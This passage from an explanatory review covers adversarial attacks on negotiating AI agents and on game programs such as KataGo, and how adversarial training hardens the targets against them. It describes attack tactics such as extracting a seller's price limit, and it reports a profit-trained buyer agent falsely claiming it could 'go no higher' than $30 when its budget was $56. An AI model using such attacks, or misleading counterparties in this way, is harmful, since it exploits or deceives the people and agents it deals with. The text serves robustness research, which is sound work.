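An attacker could also combine these methods. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained buyers lowered prices at least twice as much when the researchers gave them the seller's limit. A written tactic like that of Inject+Voss might get the seller to reveal this limit, which the trained buyer could then use. None of these studies tested that combination, so a developer who tests each attack separately could miss the more damaging combined attack.

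## Training the target against its attacker

A developer who has built an attacker can also train the target against it so that the target learns to lose less, which is called adversarial training. For programs that classify images or sentences, this usually means adding the attacker's altered inputs to the training data. A negotiation has no fixed inputs to add, because each message depends on the last reply, so Cheng and colleagues trained the target in live dialogues with their learned attacker.

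### Alternating updates

They wrote their aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ [ max over φ (attacker's score − target's score) ],

where θ stands for the target's weights and φ for the attacker's. The inner part is the lead of the best possible attacker against one particular version of the target. The outer part picks the version for which that lead is smallest.

Solving this exactly would mean fully training a new attacker after every small change to the target. Cheng and colleagues instead updated the target by reinforcement learning, updated the attacker in response, and repeated the two steps until training converged.

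The paper leaves two details unclear that affect what the target can learn. The formula implies that the target's reward is its score minus the attacker's, but the text mentions only the standard method, which in 2017 rewarded the chatbot's own score. The paper also doesn't say whether the updates changed the decision module. If only the speaking module changed, the target could learn to steer away from confusing conversations, but not to interpret them better.

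The attacker has to keep changing because a target trained against one fixed attack learns to handle that attack and little else. In the hypothetical example below, the attacker has two tactics and the target can learn either of two habits. The numbers are the attacker's advantage.

| Target's habit | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | −2 |

A target trained only against tactic A adopts habit X, and the attacker's advantage falls to −2. A new attacker then uses tactic B and leads by 4. Retraining the target only against B makes it switch to habit Y, and tactic A works again, so alternating updates can cycle between the two habits. A target that uses each habit half the time limits either tactic to an average lead of 1, the lowest worst-case lead possible here. To learn this mixture, the target has to keep practising against old attackers as well as the newest one.

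### The hardened target of 2019

Cheng and colleagues reran all their attacks on the hardened target, meaning the target after this training. "Before" in the table refers to the reinforcement-trained target.

| Attacker | Advantage before | Advantage after | Fall | Target's score before | Target's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0.05 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 5.00 | 6.64 |
| Sentence transfer | −1.19 | −2.66 | 1.47 | 6.84 | 7.59 |
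| Learned attack | 2.32 | −1.80 | 4.12 | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Preemptive attack | 0.77 | −1.77 | 2.54 | 6.01 | 7.41 |
| Reactive attack | 4.95 | 4.52 | 0.43 | 3.77 | 4.31 |
| Best white-box combination | 5.78 | 3.98 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 4.07 |
| Combination with reused sentences | 5.70 | 3.93 | 1.77 | 2.92 | 4.13 |

The average fall over the six attacks is about 2.0 points, although the abstract gives 1.5. Without the learned attack, which the target was trained against, the average is 1.6. The target therefore also became harder to exploit with attacks it had not been trained against.

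Cheng and colleagues define robustness by the worst case, which is more informative than these averages. After training, the target's lowest score against any attack rose from 2.92 to 4.07, and the attacker's highest advantage fell from 5.78 to 4.52. The reactive attack alone replaced a combination as the strongest attack.

Cheng and colleagues report that it became much harder to find a sentence that ends the dialogue quickly, and they suggest that the target has become better at reading. The reactive attack relies on such sentences. It won fewer dialogues than before the training (81% instead of 90%), which fits their observation, but its average score rose slightly, from 8.72 to 8.83.

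The hardened target also did better in ordinary play. Its agreement rate with the reinforcement-trained chatbot rose from 76.36% to 91.75%, and the two sides' combined points per completed deal rose from 13.2 to 14.3. The higher agreement rate is some evidence that the target hadn't learned to claim more than the conversation allowed, which should have made its entries conflict with an ordinary partner's more often. Such overclaiming was one possible explanation for why the learned attacker won 62.61% of dialogues but trailed on average. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't test the hardened target on people, and the 2017 chatbot had already shown that success against other chatbots may not carry over to people.

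### Was the attacker new?

Cheng and colleagues don't say which attacker produced the −1.80. It could be the one from before the hardening, the one left at the end of the alternating updates, or one trained from scratch against the finished target. Only the last would show how the target fares against someone who studies it after release.

In either case, a better attacker already existed. The ordinary reinforcement-trained chatbot, which wasn't trained to attack, trailed the hardened target by only 0.13 points. The complement rule could have widened that gap by at most 0.83, because 8.25% of the chatbot's dialogues failed and no deficit can exceed 10. Its deficit would then have been at most 0.96, about half the learned attacker's 1.80. An attacker that started as a copy of this chatbot and improved at all would do even better. The learned attacker's −1.80 is therefore not the inner maximum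 in the formula, and it doesn't show that the hardened target is safe from learned attacks.

The white-box results are firmer evidence, because those attacks calculate their messages from the target's own weights and so were in effect new attacks on the hardened target. All but the preemptive attack still led by about 4 points or more. Adversarial training did reduce the advantage of the best white-box combination, which ordinary reinforcement training for points alone had barely changed.

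A negative advantage also depends on the complement rule. Under the original rules, an attacker that expects to trail can refuse every deal and leave both sides with 0, so no amount of training could push the best attacker's advantage below 0.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the same problem in a coin-collecting game. An attacker trained only to hurt its partner learned to collect no coins, and every target scored zero regardless of its training. A negotiating agent would likewise learn little from a practice partner that rejects every offer. The researchers then limited their attackers to strategies that were sensible on their own but incompatible with the target's. These attackers exposed real weaknesses, and targets trained against them were more robust.

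### New attackers against hardened programs

In a contest between a runner and a blocker, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against an adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the retrained runner and trained another blocker against it. The new blocker won at least as often as the original had.

Retraining did change how the attack worked. The original blocker made the runner fall without touching it, while the new one lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the runner had become harder to confuse, and suggest that repeating the process on a larger scale might work.

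Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on KataGo, a Go program that had lost to an adversary weaker than human amateurs. In the original attack, KataGo forms a ring of connected stones and fails to detect that the adversary is about to capture it. After learning of the attack, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won 92% of its games against the retrained program.

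They then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Its training data still included games from earlier rounds, which should help prevent the circling in the two-tactic example. The final version beat every adversary from the earlier rounds.

The hardened program still lost to new adversaries. One, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games when the program looked at 512 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above human strength. The same adversary won only 4% of games when the program looked at 4,096 positions. The last adversary in the series had more training and won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions. Hardening had therefore increased the training an attack needed, especially against a program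 that looked further ahead, but had not stopped attacks from working.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the captured ring. People find the differences minor and can defend against all the variations in much the same way, but the program had apparently learned particular shapes instead of the general danger. A negotiating agent could have the same problem if it learned to question "you get rest" but not other ambiguous proposals for dividing the items.

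Go is an imperfect comparison. The adversary could test the program's response to any position while planning a move, which a negotiating partner can't do with a live agent. But Go allows only a limited set of moves each turn, while a negotiator can write almost anything.

Later results were similar. In the peer-reviewed 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their defences withstood attackers that adapt to them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining gave poor protection in games with several players. A stronger defence, built for two-player contests, failed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed how many there were.

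### Does training for profit protect?

Liu and colleagues tested how well their reinforcement-trained buyer held up against three hostile sellers. The begging seller pleaded for a better deal at every turn, the insulting one used threats and abuse, and the unyielding one refused almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning setting. The seller's average gain is given as a share of the surplus, calculated from the deal rates and the shares in closed deals, with failed deals counted as 0.

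| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Deals closed | Seller's gain | GPT-5.4's reward | Deals closed | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.766 | 92% | 0.15 | 0.402 | 92% | 0.52 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.380 | 89% | 0.52 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.37 | 0.126 | 64% | 0.48 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | 0.35 | −0.001 | 7% | 0.06 |

The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 against every seller, but some of the figures are doubtful. The paper's appendix gives GPT-5.4 rewards of 0.227 against the insulting seller and 0.026 against the unyielding one, apparently from a separate run with half as many negotiations. The deal rates and seller's gains in those two rows come from the appendix. The trained buyer's rewards against the hostile sellers also look too high for its deal rates. If its reported shares cover only closed deals, the rewards should be about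 0.54, 0.37 and 0.05.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low rewards of GPT-5.4 and similar models against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 earned nearly as much from that seller as from the default one, so the begging had little effect on GPT-5.4, which was already a weaker bargainer.

The seller's results are more worrying for the owner of the trained buyer. Against GPT-5.4, insults and stubbornness didn't benefit the seller, because too many deals failed. Against the trained buyer, both more than doubled the seller's gain if the reported shares exclude failed deals. If the shares include them, the insulting and unyielding sellers still gained 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.15 for the default seller. Although training for profit raised the buyer's earnings, a seller interested only in profit would therefore have a reason to be hostile to the trained buyer but not to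 GPT-5.4.

These sellers were also much weaker opponents than a trained attacker would be. Each was the same Qwen model that the buyer had practised against, with a short paragraph added to its instructions. None of them learned from earlier negotiations which tactics worked on this buyer. The unyielding seller kept refusing even when a small concession would have closed a profitable deal, whereas a seller trained for profit would learn to concede at that point. Liu, Chen and colleagues later trained a seller against this buyer, and it got the buyer to pay much higher prices.

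### Costs and alternatives

In Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence over the nine rounds. For a negotiating agent, the computing power needed would depend on how much practice each new attacker needs. If each needed as many dialogues as Liu and colleagues' buyer, nine rounds would take about 276,000 negotiations, not counting any used to train the target.

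Hardening can also make a program worse at its ordinary job. The runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. When they mixed both opponents, it did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains language models as attacker and defender at the same time, uses a penalty that should limit this kind of damage. The defender maximises

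average reward − β × D,

where D measures how far its word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty preserves more of the original behaviour but leaves less room to learn a defence.

Training for profit has other drawbacks. The trained buyer lost more deals to the begging seller than GPT-5.4 did. It also told the cologne seller that it could "go no higher" than $30 when its budget was $56. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured a similar fall in honesty. A company that trains its agent this way may therefore get better prices, but from an agent that misleads its suppliers.

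A fixed price limit, enforced by ordinary software outside the language model, takes almost no resources compared with training the target. The software doesn't have to recognise an attack, so a new attacker can't get past it by finding better wording. Adding an instruction to the model, such as the paragraph Jain and colleagues tested, doesn't guarantee that protection.

However, a limit only prevents deals that are worse than no deal. Liu and colleagues' software blocked every reply in which the seller went below its cost, yet the trained buyer still took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed. In the cologne example, the seller sold at $30, above its cost of $23.24, but made only $6.76.

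The owner could set the limit above cost. With a minimum price of $40, the seller would make a profit of at least $16.76 on every sale, however skilled the buyer. But it would lose every customer with a budget below $40, including one who would have paid $35, for a profit of $11.76.

The item game allows a similar check, because a program can count the points in a division before the target enters it. With a minimum of 4 points, the target in the "take book" dialogue could not have entered the division that gave it 2. It could have asked what the attacker meant instead. The rule would also block honest deals worth 1 to 3 points, even though any deal in this game is at least as good as none.
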